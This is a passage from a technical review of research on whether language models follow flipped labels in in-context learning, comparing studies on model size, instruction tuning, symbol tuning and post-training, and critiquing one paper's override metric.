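A search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no flipped-label test on the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026, or on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Recent tests use much smaller models. For example, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't flip their labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, reports that even models of 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters can learn flipped labels to some extent.

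The latter paper also covers state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token, and models that combine this design with the standard transformer. The demonstrations improved all of these models' accuracy on flipped labels, though models with attention gained the most as examples were added. A model that starts far below chance can improve and still give mostly ordinary labels, so a gain alone doesn't prove an override.

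In a related experiment, Liu gave base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model answered "dog" more than 12% of the time, so even a very small model can override its prior when it only has to repeat a label. Following flipped labels is harder, because the model also has to infer which label goes with which input.

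The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which ran the strong-prior tasks on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On Resisting Correction, all the models did better with longer reasoning. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These experiments varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so they can't show whether larger reasoning models are more likely to follow flipped labels.

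## Can small models follow flipped labels if they see enough examples?

Wei and colleagues put 32 demonstrations in each flipped-label prompt, and their small models mostly kept to the ordinary labels. When Kossen and colleagues gave 140 film reviews with flipped labels to LLaMA-2-7B, it mostly followed the flipped labels. So small models might be able to follow flipped labels but need more demonstrations than large ones. Papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about this, partly because they measure different things.

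*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* makes the strongest claim that small models cannot follow flipped labels. Its author, Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But the paper defines this rate in a way that makes any other result impossible.

### An override rate that can only be zero

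Krishna Kumar used eight datasets, including the film reviews of SST-2, the hate-speech comments of ETHOS and the news articles of AG News. Each prompt had one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The flipped prompts swapped the labels in tasks with two labels and moved every label one place along in tasks with three or four.

Let $y^*$ be the true label of a test item, $\phi(y^*)$ the label that the flipped demonstrations would give it, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. The semantic override rate is

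$$P\left[\hat{y} = y^* \text{ and } \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\right]$$

An answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can do this, because the flip changes every label. For example, if a review's true label is "POS", its flipped label is "NEG". A model would therefore score zero whether it reversed all its answers, ignored the demonstrations or guessed at random.

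Krishna Kumar stresses that the rate was zero in all 320 combinations of model, task and random seed, but no amount of data could have changed it. The paper's introduction describes the rate differently, as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped mapping. That would be a sensible measure:

$$P\left[\hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\right]$$

The paper reports this figure as "prompt alignment". With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B had a prompt alignment of 52.6% on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, another set of film reviews.

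The paper also concludes that flipped demonstrations produce incoherent answers that fit neither the true labels nor the demonstrated ones. No scored answer can do this in a task with two labels, because Krishna Kumar excluded answers that matched no label. Each remaining answer matches either the true label or the flipped one, so the model's accuracy of 47.4% on SST-2 and its prompt alignment of 52.6% add up to 100%.

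### What the eight models did with flipped film reviews

The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more informative than the override rate. The table gives the SST-2 accuracies, scored against the true labels. The last column is the flip score, also used for the 2023 results, which estimates the share of answers a model reversed.

| Model | Normal labels, 8 demonstrations | Flipped, 1 | Flipped, 2 | Flipped, 4 | Flipped, 8 | Flip score at 8 |
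|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% | 0.37 |
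| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% | 0.25 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 0.11 |

With only eight demonstrations, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the flipped label to 62.6% of the reviews, and to 58.9% on IMDB. The override is far from complete, but these results contradict the claim that models of this size can't follow flipped labels.

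To get down to 37.4%, a model has to connect what a review says with the flipped label. Krishna Kumar drew the demonstrations at random without balancing the classes, so about 29% of the eight-demonstration prompts should contain six or more examples with the same label. But a model that always gave the more common label would still be right about half the time, because which label is more common does not depend on the review being tested.

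The instruction-tuned version's 52.6% is harder to interpret because the model may either have followed the flipped labels on about half of the reviews or have given many reviews the same label regardless of their content.

All eight models were less accurate with eight flipped demonstrations than with four. In six of them, going from four to eight lowered accuracy more than either earlier doubling did. The experiment therefore stopped while the effect was still growing, and it can't show how accurate the models would have been with more demonstrations.

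Size does not explain which models reversed more of their answers. Gemma-3-12B reversed a smaller share than LLaMA-3.2-3B, and Gemma-3-4B reversed fewer than Gemma-3-1B. The models come from different developers and most had further training after pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

### Where the negative result holds up better

The models did much worse when there were more than two labels. On AG News, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated label only 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. About 35% of its answers were neither. The description of incoherent answers fits here, because the demonstrations made the model give the true labels less often without teaching it the new ones. However, with eight demonstrations and four categories, the model had seen only about two examples of each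 category.

A model can score low on a two-label task without overriding its prior knowledge. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 34.8% with eight flipped demonstrations. But it scored only 42.9% with eight correct ones and 33.6% with one, so it was probably giving most pairs the same answer in all three conditions. On ETHOS, Gemma-3-1B scored 35.9% with flipped labels but only 30.2% with no demonstrations, so it had no useful prior to override.

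Flipped demonstrations can even raise accuracy. On QQP, the dataset of question pairs, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 40.6% without demonstrations and 71.6% with eight flipped ones. Min and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations helped despite having random labels.

Krishna Kumar also argues that ordinary demonstrations merely refine a model's prior, since most of its correct answers match those it gives without demonstrations. On SST-2, 86.4% of the instruction-tuned LLaMA's answers were both correct and unchanged. But it was 90.4% accurate without demonstrations and 92.5% accurate with eight, so the two sets of correct answers had to overlap on at least

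$$90.4\% + 92.5\% - 100\% = 82.9\%$$

of the reviews. The high overlap therefore follows mostly from the high accuracies. On QQP, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4% with correct demonstrations, only 34.9% of the answers stayed the same. The demonstrations changed most of the model's answers there, which is hard to describe as refinement, although the model may only have stopped favoring one label.

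### The instruction still asks for the ordinary labels

Every prompt in this experiment began with an instruction, which was the same whether the demonstrations had normal or flipped labels. For film reviews, it told the model that it was a sentiment classifier and asked it to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG". A model that followed the flipped demonstrations therefore had to go against both its prior and the instruction.

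The instruction may have made flipped labels harder to follow than in Wei and colleagues' prompts, which had no instruction, based on Yoo and colleagues' results. Krishna Kumar did not run the same prompts without the instruction, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

Kossen and colleagues found that some instructions improved results with flipped labels on several datasets besides film reviews, including SUBJ, ETHOS-style hate-speech detection and AG News. The instruction in the 2025 experiment was a problem because it favored the original labels over the flipped ones.

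Prompt length may also have mattered. Krishna Kumar cut prompts with demonstrations to 2,048 tokens by removing text from the beginning. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 passages, so some prompts with eight IMDB demonstrations probably lost the instruction and the first demonstrations. Mistral-7B gave the flipped label to 63% of IMDB reviews but only 39% of SST-2 reviews, and losing the instruction could be one reason. But its accuracy on IMDB with correct labels also fell, from 90.9% with four demonstrations to 76.0% with eight, so the long prompts may simply have caused more errors.

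Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations alone are not enough for models of this size and that developers need other methods, such as symbol tuning. But *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* reports that even symbol-tuned models only match or slightly exceed random guessing on flipped labels. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B did equally well on film reviews without symbol tuning.

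### Do models with about a billion parameters learn flipped tasks?

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu reached the opposite conclusion about even smaller models. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids) and reported that all of them could learn flipped tasks.

They used 16 datasets from Min and colleagues' study, with 4 to 32 demonstrations per prompt. In each dataset, they replaced every label with a different one and scored the answers against the new labels, so a higher score means the model followed the flip more closely. They measured success as the gain over the same model's score on the flipped task without demonstrations, not over chance.

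The table gives the macro-F1 scores, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Type | Flipped, no demonstrations | Flipped, 32 demonstrations | Normal, no demonstrations | Normal, 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | transformer | 37.7 | 44.8 | 33.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | transformer | 38.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | transformer | 35.6 | 44.8 | 28.7 | 37.4 |
| Hymba-1.5B | hybrid | 34.6 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 39.8 |
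| Zamba2-1.2B | hybrid | 34.4 | 41.6 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Mamba-1.4B | state-space | 35.2 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | state-space | 35.8 | 41.3 | 34.1 | 34.9 |

The gains on flipped tasks range from 5.5 to 9.2 points. The paper gives no chance level, and the datasets differ in their number of labels. If half the datasets had two labels and half had three, all equally common, random guessing would score about 42 on average, and always giving the same label would score 25. By this rough estimate, the models started somewhat below random guessing and ended near or slightly above it. Some of the gain could come from the models using all the labels more evenly.

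A more serious problem is that, on average, these models had no measurable preference for the true labels before they saw any examples. A model with a useful prior should do much better on the normal task than on the flipped one without demonstrations. Six of the seven models did slightly or clearly better on the flipped task, and Zamba2 did equally well on both. The models may have learned something about the new mapping, but the experiment can't show that they overrode a prior.

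Another condition gives better evidence that the demonstrations' labels affected the answers. Wang, Tse and Zhu gave every demonstration a wrong label but scored the answers against the true ones. With 32 demonstrations, all seven models scored between 21.8 and 29.0, lower than each had scored without demonstrations. Zamba2, for example, fell from 34.5 to 22.9. In tasks with two labels, making every label wrong is the same as flipping them, so the models seem to have moved from the true labels toward the demonstrated ones.

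With 32 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-1.5B was the only model that did better on the normal tasks than on the flipped ones. Its score on the normal tasks rose from 33.8 to 44.0 with the first eight demonstrations, while its score on the flipped tasks barely changed, from 37.7 to 37.5. The flipped-task score then rose to 40.8 with 16 demonstrations and 44.8 with 32. Testing with no more than eight demonstrations would have made the model appear unable to learn the flipped tasks.

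### Longer prompts

Among the recent studies, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses the longest flipped-label prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations from Financial Phrasebank, replacing each of the three labels with another according to a fixed rule. For each number of demonstrations, they averaged the probability that the model gave to the changed label over 100 random sequences.

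They compared this task with several in which the model had to adopt a persona. The prompt in these tasks asked whether the model would make certain statements, and the demonstrations gave the "Yes" or "No" answers of, for example, a psychopath. As the number of demonstrations grew, the probability of an answer that fit the persona rose slowly, then quickly as it passed 50%, then leveled off. The model completed this change within 128 demonstrations. It needed substantially more demonstrations to follow the changed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

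Such a curve could explain why tests with few examples show little or no flipping. A prompt with eight examples may fall on the early, flat part of the curve, where the model still predicts the ordinary labels but with decreasing confidence.

Testing with too few demonstrations could also make a difference in learning speed look like a difference in ability. Suppose a large model starts to favor the flipped labels after 12 demonstrations and a small one after 60. In an experiment with 32 demonstrations, only the large model would flip its answers, but with 128, both would.

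Bigelow and colleagues found some support for this idea when they ran the persona tasks on LLaMA-3.1-70B. It often matched a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. They did not report a flipped-label test on the 70B model, so it is unclear whether size has the same effect on that task. Both models were also instruction-tuned, which may affect how readily they follow flipped labels.

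Bigelow and colleagues took their sentiment task from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues about prompts with very large numbers of demonstrations. Krishna Kumar later cited that work as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples, while Liu cited it as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases. Both claims can be true if the number of demonstrations needed depends on the model.

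### Can more demonstrations make up for a smaller model?

Adding demonstrations doesn't always help. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) flipped the answers to a navigation puzzle that asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. The right answer became "No" if it does and "Yes" if it doesn't. Gemma-2-27B, which is more than twice as large as any model in Krishna Kumar's experiment, struggled severely to learn this from demonstrations alone.

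Bornschein and colleagues tried prompts with up to 100 demonstrations in the same set of puzzles and reasoning tasks, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The task is also harder than flipping the labels on film reviews, because the model has to follow the steps and work out the true answer before giving the opposite one. If it often gets the true answer wrong, the demonstrations will not seem to follow a consistent rule.

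The model did much better when the researchers used the examples to fine-tune it, adjusting its weights to fit them. It did best when they fine-tuned it on prompts that contained demonstrations. The examples therefore held enough information to learn the flipped task, but the unmodified model couldn't make full use of that information in the prompt. Telling the model that all the answers were flipped further improved the results of both kinds of fine-tuning.

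Bornschein and colleagues found a similar limit on a task that doesn't require overriding what the labels mean. The model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, depending on a running count. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 20% of the sequences entirely right with 100 demonstrations, while Gemma-2-27B barely reached 2% even with 300. Google has not said how large Gemini 1.5 Pro is, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

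Tests with images also suggest that examples help large models more. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text. They edited pictures to contradict what the models expect, for example by giving a peacock three legs, and asked the models simple questions about the pictures. A model that relies on its prior says the peacock has two legs.

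They then added demonstrations with correct answers, including some with edited pictures. The table shows how 16 demonstrations changed four Qwen3-VL models' accuracy on the edited pictures.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Color | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
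| Position of one object relative to another | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The two larger models improved on every task, and always by more than the two smaller ones did. The larger models' overall accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so the demonstrations did more than teach them the answer format. The smaller models' gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures.

The model only has to follow the demonstrations rather than its prior expectations. Words keep their usual meanings, so "three" still means three. Even so, with the same number of demonstrations, this kind of override also depended on model size. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't show whether hundreds would have helped the smaller ones.

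### Copying a label is not the same as reversing a rule

In Liu's experiment, very small models seemed to override their priors easily when every demonstration had the same label. After eight demonstrations all labeled "cat", four of the six models never labeled a description of a dog correctly, and the other two did so 1% and 12% of the time. When the demonstrations contained equal numbers of both labels, accuracy on these descriptions ranged from 51% to 86%.

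But a prompt with only one label can't teach a reversed rule, because it never shows that cats and dogs should get different labels. A model can follow the examples by answering "cat" every time. The table shows why Liu's main measure can't distinguish this from a true reversal.

| What the model does | Answer for a dog | Answer for a cat | Accuracy on dogs | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
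| Uses its prior | dog | cat | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the label "cat" | cat | cat | 0% | 50% |
| Reverses the labels | cat | dog | 0% | 0% |

A model that copies the label "cat" and a model that reverses the labels would both call a dog a cat, but they would give different answers for a cat. Testing both animals would therefore distinguish copying from reversing. Liu left the cat descriptions out of the accuracy figures because the models would get them "trivially correct" after seeing only the label "cat", which would hide the effect. That reason describes copying, since a model that had reversed the labels would get the cat descriptions wrong.

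Liu's other results also fit copying:

- Reversing the roles of the two animals had the same effect. After eight demonstrations labeled "dog", the models failed to recognize cats.
- With four possible animals and demonstrations that all had the same label, three models never gave the right answer for an animal with a different label.
- Pythia-1B still scored 0% after 16 demonstrations with one label, compared with 65% when the labels were balanced. Doubling the number of demonstrations gave it more copies of the label but no information about when to use another.
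- Changing one of the eight labels could be enough to undo the effect. When the exception came last, just before the test item, accuracy went from 0% to 100%. When it came first, it made no difference.

The last result shows how strongly the order of the demonstrations can influence a small model. Unbalanced prompts are also risky in flipped-label tests, because a model may be repeating the most common or most recent label. A sound test needs demonstrations with both labels in equal numbers and random order, and test items from both classes. Copying then gives about 50% accuracy, and only a model that links inputs to the reversed labels can score well below that. Wei and colleagues' experiment met these conditions, but Liu's balanced prompts did not have flipped labels.

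### The tests side by side

The evidence that small models can follow flipped labels is strongest for two-label tasks they already do well. On film reviews, LLaMA-2-7B and the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the flipped label more often than the true one. Tasks with more labels or several steps of reasoning seem much harder to flip. None of these studies tested the same small models on a range from a few to several hundred balanced, flipped demonstrations, so it remains unclear how far more examples can make up for a model's small size.

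The outcomes below come from different measures and can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Model size | Demonstrations | Prompt | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* | 1–12B | 1–8 | Flipped film-review labels, with an instruction naming the ordinary task | Accuracy against true labels | 37.4% to 81.6% with 8 demonstrations |
| *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* | 1–1.5B | 4–32 | Every label replaced by another, on 16 datasets | Macro-F1 against the new labels | From 34.4–38.5 without demonstrations to 41.3–46.5 with 32 |
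| Kossen and colleagues | 7B (LLaMA-2) | Up to 140 | Flipped film-review labels | Gap in accuracy between normal and flipped labels | 34 points, with most answers following the flip |
| *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* | 8B | Up to 128 | Three financial-news labels replaced by a fixed rule | Probability of the changed label | More demonstrations needed than for personas |
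| Bornschein and colleagues | 27B | Up to 100 | "Yes" and "No" exchanged in a navigation puzzle | Accuracy against flipped labels | Severe difficulty without fine-tuning |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 4–235B | 16 | Edited pictures with correct answers | Change in accuracy on edited pictures | −11.5 to +11 points at 4B and 8B, +5.2 to +39.8 at 32B and 235B |
| Liu | 0.8–8B | 8 | The same label on every demonstration | Accuracy on items from the other class | 0% to 12%, from copying the label |

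## How does training after pretraining change the effect?

Further training can change how a model responds to flipped labels without making the model larger. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models worse at following flipped labels at every size. A later method, symbol tuning, restored the ability to about its original level.

### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The two models in each pair share their pretraining, so instruction tuning should account for any difference between them. Because the labels in the tuning data keep their ordinary meanings, a model could get better at the tuning tasks by learning more from the demonstrations or by relying more on the label words. Its accuracy with normal labels wouldn't show which.

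With unrelated labels, instruction tuning raised accuracy on average. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched PaLM-62B, while the larger models gained less. But the effect depended on the task. Flan-PaLM-8B scored 28 points higher than PaLM-8B on film reviews but 23 points lower on SUBJ. The instruction-tuning data did not include SUBJ, whereas review sentiment is a standard part of such collections. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice at judging reviews rather than a better ability to learn new labels.

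With one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets, far below chance. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't answering "Foo" or "Bar" at all. The problem disappeared with two demonstrations per class.

With flipped labels, by contrast, Flan-PaLM kept to the ordinary labels more than PaLM did on every dataset and at every size. Even at 540 billion parameters, its average accuracy never fell below chance, so size alone is not enough to make a model override its prior knowledge.

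Both results make sense if instruction tuning strengthens the prior more than it strengthens learning from demonstrations. Suppose that in a base model the demonstrations add 3 nats to the margin in favor of the demonstrated label, and the meaning of the words adds 2 nats in favor of the ordinary label. With flipped labels the margin is $3 - 2 = +1$, so the model follows the flip. Now suppose tuning raises the effect of the demonstrations to 4 nats and the effect of meaning to 6. With unrelated labels only the demonstrations matter, so the margin rises from 3 to 4 and the model does better. But with flipped labels the margin falls to $4 - 6 = -2$, and the model returns to the ordinary answer.

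### Why did text-davinci-002 flip its answers?

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was also tuned to follow instructions, yet it gave the flipped label on most items. Wei and colleagues don't explain why Flan-PaLM behaved differently, but at least two other differences between the models could account for it.

One difference is the tuning data. Google used a very large collection of language tasks, many with a fixed set of labels. Flan-PaLM was therefore trained on many prompts like those in the experiment, always with labels used in their usual sense. OpenAI used answers written by people and highly rated answers from its models. If few of those answers were labels for a list of examples, the tuning would have done less to tie label words to their usual meanings.

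The other is the base model, code-davinci-002, which had learned from code as well as ordinary text. In a program, a name means whatever the programmer defines it to mean, so training on code might make a model more likely to accept a new meaning for a word. If the base model followed flipped labels very strongly, it could have lost some of that tendency during tuning and still ended well below chance.

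Comparing the two OpenAI models would help separate these explanations, but the paper and the blog post differ on which model the published figures belong to. If both models got those scores, the tuning made hardly any difference.

Other instruction-tuned models also follow flipped labels to some extent. The larger Llama chat models in Shi and colleagues' experiment did so more than the smaller ones. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't always prevent a model from overriding its prior.

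### How symbol tuning works

Two months after the flipped-label paper, Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues tried to repair the loss. Their paper, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, starts from the observation that a model in instruction tuning rarely needs the demonstrations, because the instruction and the label words already reveal the task. They removed both clues. A training prompt takes four steps to build:

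1. Choose one of 22 classification datasets, which cover tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and topic.
2. Draw 2 to 10 demonstrations per class and put them in one of ten simple formats, without an instruction.
3. Replace each label with an arbitrary symbol from a set of about 30,000, made up of whole numbers, combinations of letters, and English words. Every example of a class gets the same symbol.
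4. Train the model to produce the right symbol.

In one prompt, favorable reviews might have the label "table" and unfavorable ones "462". The next prompt uses different symbols, so memorizing them doesn't help, and the model has to work out the mapping from the demonstrations each time.

Wei, Hou and colleagues applied this to Flan-PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and to a second 62-billion-parameter version pretrained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 780 billion. The method added little training time, about an hour on 64 of Google's AI chips for the 8-billion-parameter model.

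They tested the models on eleven datasets that neither the symbol tuning nor the instruction tuning had used. Six have two labels, which could be flipped: SUBJ, hate speech, adverse drug reactions, unfair terms of service, complaints on Twitter, and court rulings that overrule earlier ones. Each prompt had four demonstrations per class. This time the researchers flipped the labels of the test items too, so high accuracy means a model follows the demonstrations.

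### An 8-billion-parameter model improves without growing

The table gives the average accuracy on flipped labels. As a control, Wei, Hou and colleagues gave each model the same number of extra training steps on ordinary instruction-tuning data. The last two columns are flip scores, which are not in the paper and estimate the share of answers that a model reversed. The score is $(a + c - 1)/(2a - 1)$, where $a$ is the accuracy with normal labels on the same six datasets and $c$ is the accuracy with flipped labels. This formula assumes that every answer uses one of the two labels.

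| Model | Flan-PaLM | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning | Flip score before | Flip score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Before symbol tuning, the models hardly responded to flipped labels in the prompt, and the largest model followed them no better than the smallest. Symbol tuning raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26.5 to 35 points, although its training prompts contained none. More instruction tuning had no such effect, so the gain came from the symbols rather than the extra training steps.

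Symbol tuning took the 8-billion-parameter model from almost never reversing its answers to reversing more than half of them, which is a serious problem for the idea that overriding a prior requires a very large model. The smaller model came within 2 points of the symbol-tuned 540-billion-parameter model, which is almost 70 times its size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the largest model had only 1,000 steps of symbol tuning and the others had 4,000. But the largest model started to get worse after 1,000 steps, so more of the same training would probably not have helped it.

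The models still fell well short of a full reversal. The six datasets had only 400 test items in total, so the averages have a margin of error of about 5 points. The results at 8 and 540 billion parameters are consistent with guessing, and Wei, Hou and colleagues say that average performance was not significantly better than chance. But they report that symbol-tuned models did much better than chance on three of the six datasets (SUBJ, Twitter complaints and court rulings). An average near 50% can therefore reflect real overrides on some tasks and a persistent prior on others.

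Symbol-tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM base models, or better, so PaLM-540B can't have been far above chance on these tasks either. In the earlier paper, however, PaLM followed flipped labels on up to about 69% of items. The earlier prompts had four times as many demonstrations and came mostly from other datasets, so the size effect in base models also depends on how it is tested.

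### Words work better than numbers

Wei, Hou and colleagues also tuned separate models on each type of symbol. The table shows these models' accuracy on flipped labels and on unrelated labels without an instruction. Chance accuracy is 50% on flipped labels. On unrelated labels it is 42.4%, because some of the eleven datasets have three labels.

| Symbols used in tuning | Flipped, 8B | Flipped, 62B | Unrelated, 8B | Unrelated, 62B |
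|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Flan-PaLM) | 26.5% | 23.8% | 44.2% | 50.5% |
| Numbers | 33.3% | 30.7% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| Letter combinations | 34.3% | 33.5% | 54.7% | 59.4% |
| Words | 54.8% | 54.2% | 54.9% | 60.7% |

At 8 billion parameters, letter combinations and words worked equally well for teaching the model to learn unrelated labels. But only words brought its accuracy on flipped labels above 50%, about 20 points higher than letter combinations did. The same thing happened at 62 billion parameters. Learning a new mapping and overriding an old one are therefore partly separate skills, and training can improve the first without improving the second much.

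A likely reason is that words already have meanings. A model trained on labels that are numbers or strings of letters can learn to use the demonstrations when a label looks meaningless, and still rely on the usual meanings of words such as "positive". If the training labels are misleading words, the model has to learn to disregard their meanings.

The amount of symbol tuning also mattered. Training on a mixture of ordinary instruction tuning and only 16% symbol tuning brought most of the benefit with unrelated labels, but accuracy on flipped labels kept rising as the share of symbol tuning increased.

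The smallest model became better at ignoring the usual meaning of a label but worse at using that meaning when it was correct. With normal labels and no instruction, its average accuracy on the eleven datasets fell from 61.6% to 54.3%, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model had begun to treat even helpful labels as arbitrary. Size may therefore still matter for both ignoring misleading labels and using helpful ones.

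*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with questions that ask a model to reason from a premise that contradicts its prior knowledge. In small-scale simulations, models learned to do this almost perfectly if such questions appeared throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning them to do it after pretraining worked poorly, and a control task indicated that general forgetting was not the reason. The paper suggests that commercial models may have an additional bias toward their prior knowledge because developers train them to be factual.

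### Training on the flipped task itself

Symbol tuning prepares a model for tasks it hasn't seen, whereas Bornschein and colleagues trained a model on the task they wanted it to do. In their combined method, each training sequence is a prompt full of examples from that task, and the model learns to predict every answer in it. At test time, its prompt again contains demonstrations. They compared this method with demonstrations alone and with ordinary fine-tuning on single examples.

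Gemma-2-27B learned the flipped navigation puzzle best with the combined method, but all three methods began below chance. With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than the two methods that used demonstrations only because its results were closer to guessing. With demonstrations, the model was already solving the puzzle and giving the ordinary answer, which is wrong under the flipped labels. A low score on flipped labels can therefore mean that the model is good at the underlying task.

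Training also made up for the smaller model's size on tasks with normal answers. Across 23 sets of puzzles and reasoning problems, most with 150 examples to learn from, Gemma-2-2B scored 37.6% from demonstrations alone and 67.5% with the combined method. Gemma-2-27B scored 64.2% from demonstrations alone.

The improvement on the flipped puzzle is weaker evidence about in-context learning than the symbol-tuning result is. Bornschein and colleagues trained the model on flipped answers, so it learned the reversed rule during training and no longer had to get it from the prompt.

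### Models after preference training

Developers now usually follow instruction tuning with preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people or other models rate highly. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Recent studies compare models before and after these stages, but mostly on tasks other than flipped labels.

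The broadest comparison comes from Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*. They distinguish tasks where examples only bring out what a model knows from tasks where the model must move away from its prior, such as predicting how a particular person will answer the next survey question, given that person's earlier answers. They tested base and fully post-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave the post-trained versions the best of three prompt formats.

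On tasks that required models to move away from their prior knowledge, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the loss of flexibility was not part of a general decline in performance.

Post-training harmed the models' probabilities more than their answers. On a survey of people's values, it lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its average loss from 1.50 to 4.10 nats. The post-trained model was wrong slightly more often and much more confident when it was wrong. Sorensen and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including priors that demonstrations can't easily override and too much training on questions with a single right answer. They compared only the first and last versions of each model, so they can't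 tell which stage caused the decline.

Their remedy resembles symbol tuning. They trained the base models on long series of examples, each series from one person or source, so that the models had to adapt to the examples in the prompt. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models were as accurate as the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2.

Base models also tend to accept a statement that conflicts with their knowledge more readily than tuned models do when the prompt simply asserts it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the base version of Qwen2.5-7B accepted a wrong answer stated in the prompt on 90% of 100 math problems, and the instruction-tuned version did so on 59%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally accepted contradictory beliefs in the prompt at least as often as their tuned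 versions, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1% more than its base version. Resisting a false statement is often desirable, and a model can accept one without learning any rule from examples.

### Does training for reasoning make models more stubborn?

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) notes that these models are known to do worse when the prompt contains several examples, and reports that they fall back on familiar patterns of reasoning when an instruction asks for something unusual. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that training for reasoning or mathematics generally made models rely less on how common a word is when predicting text late in a passage. The two findings don't conflict, because word frequency is a very different kind of prior from the meaning of a label.

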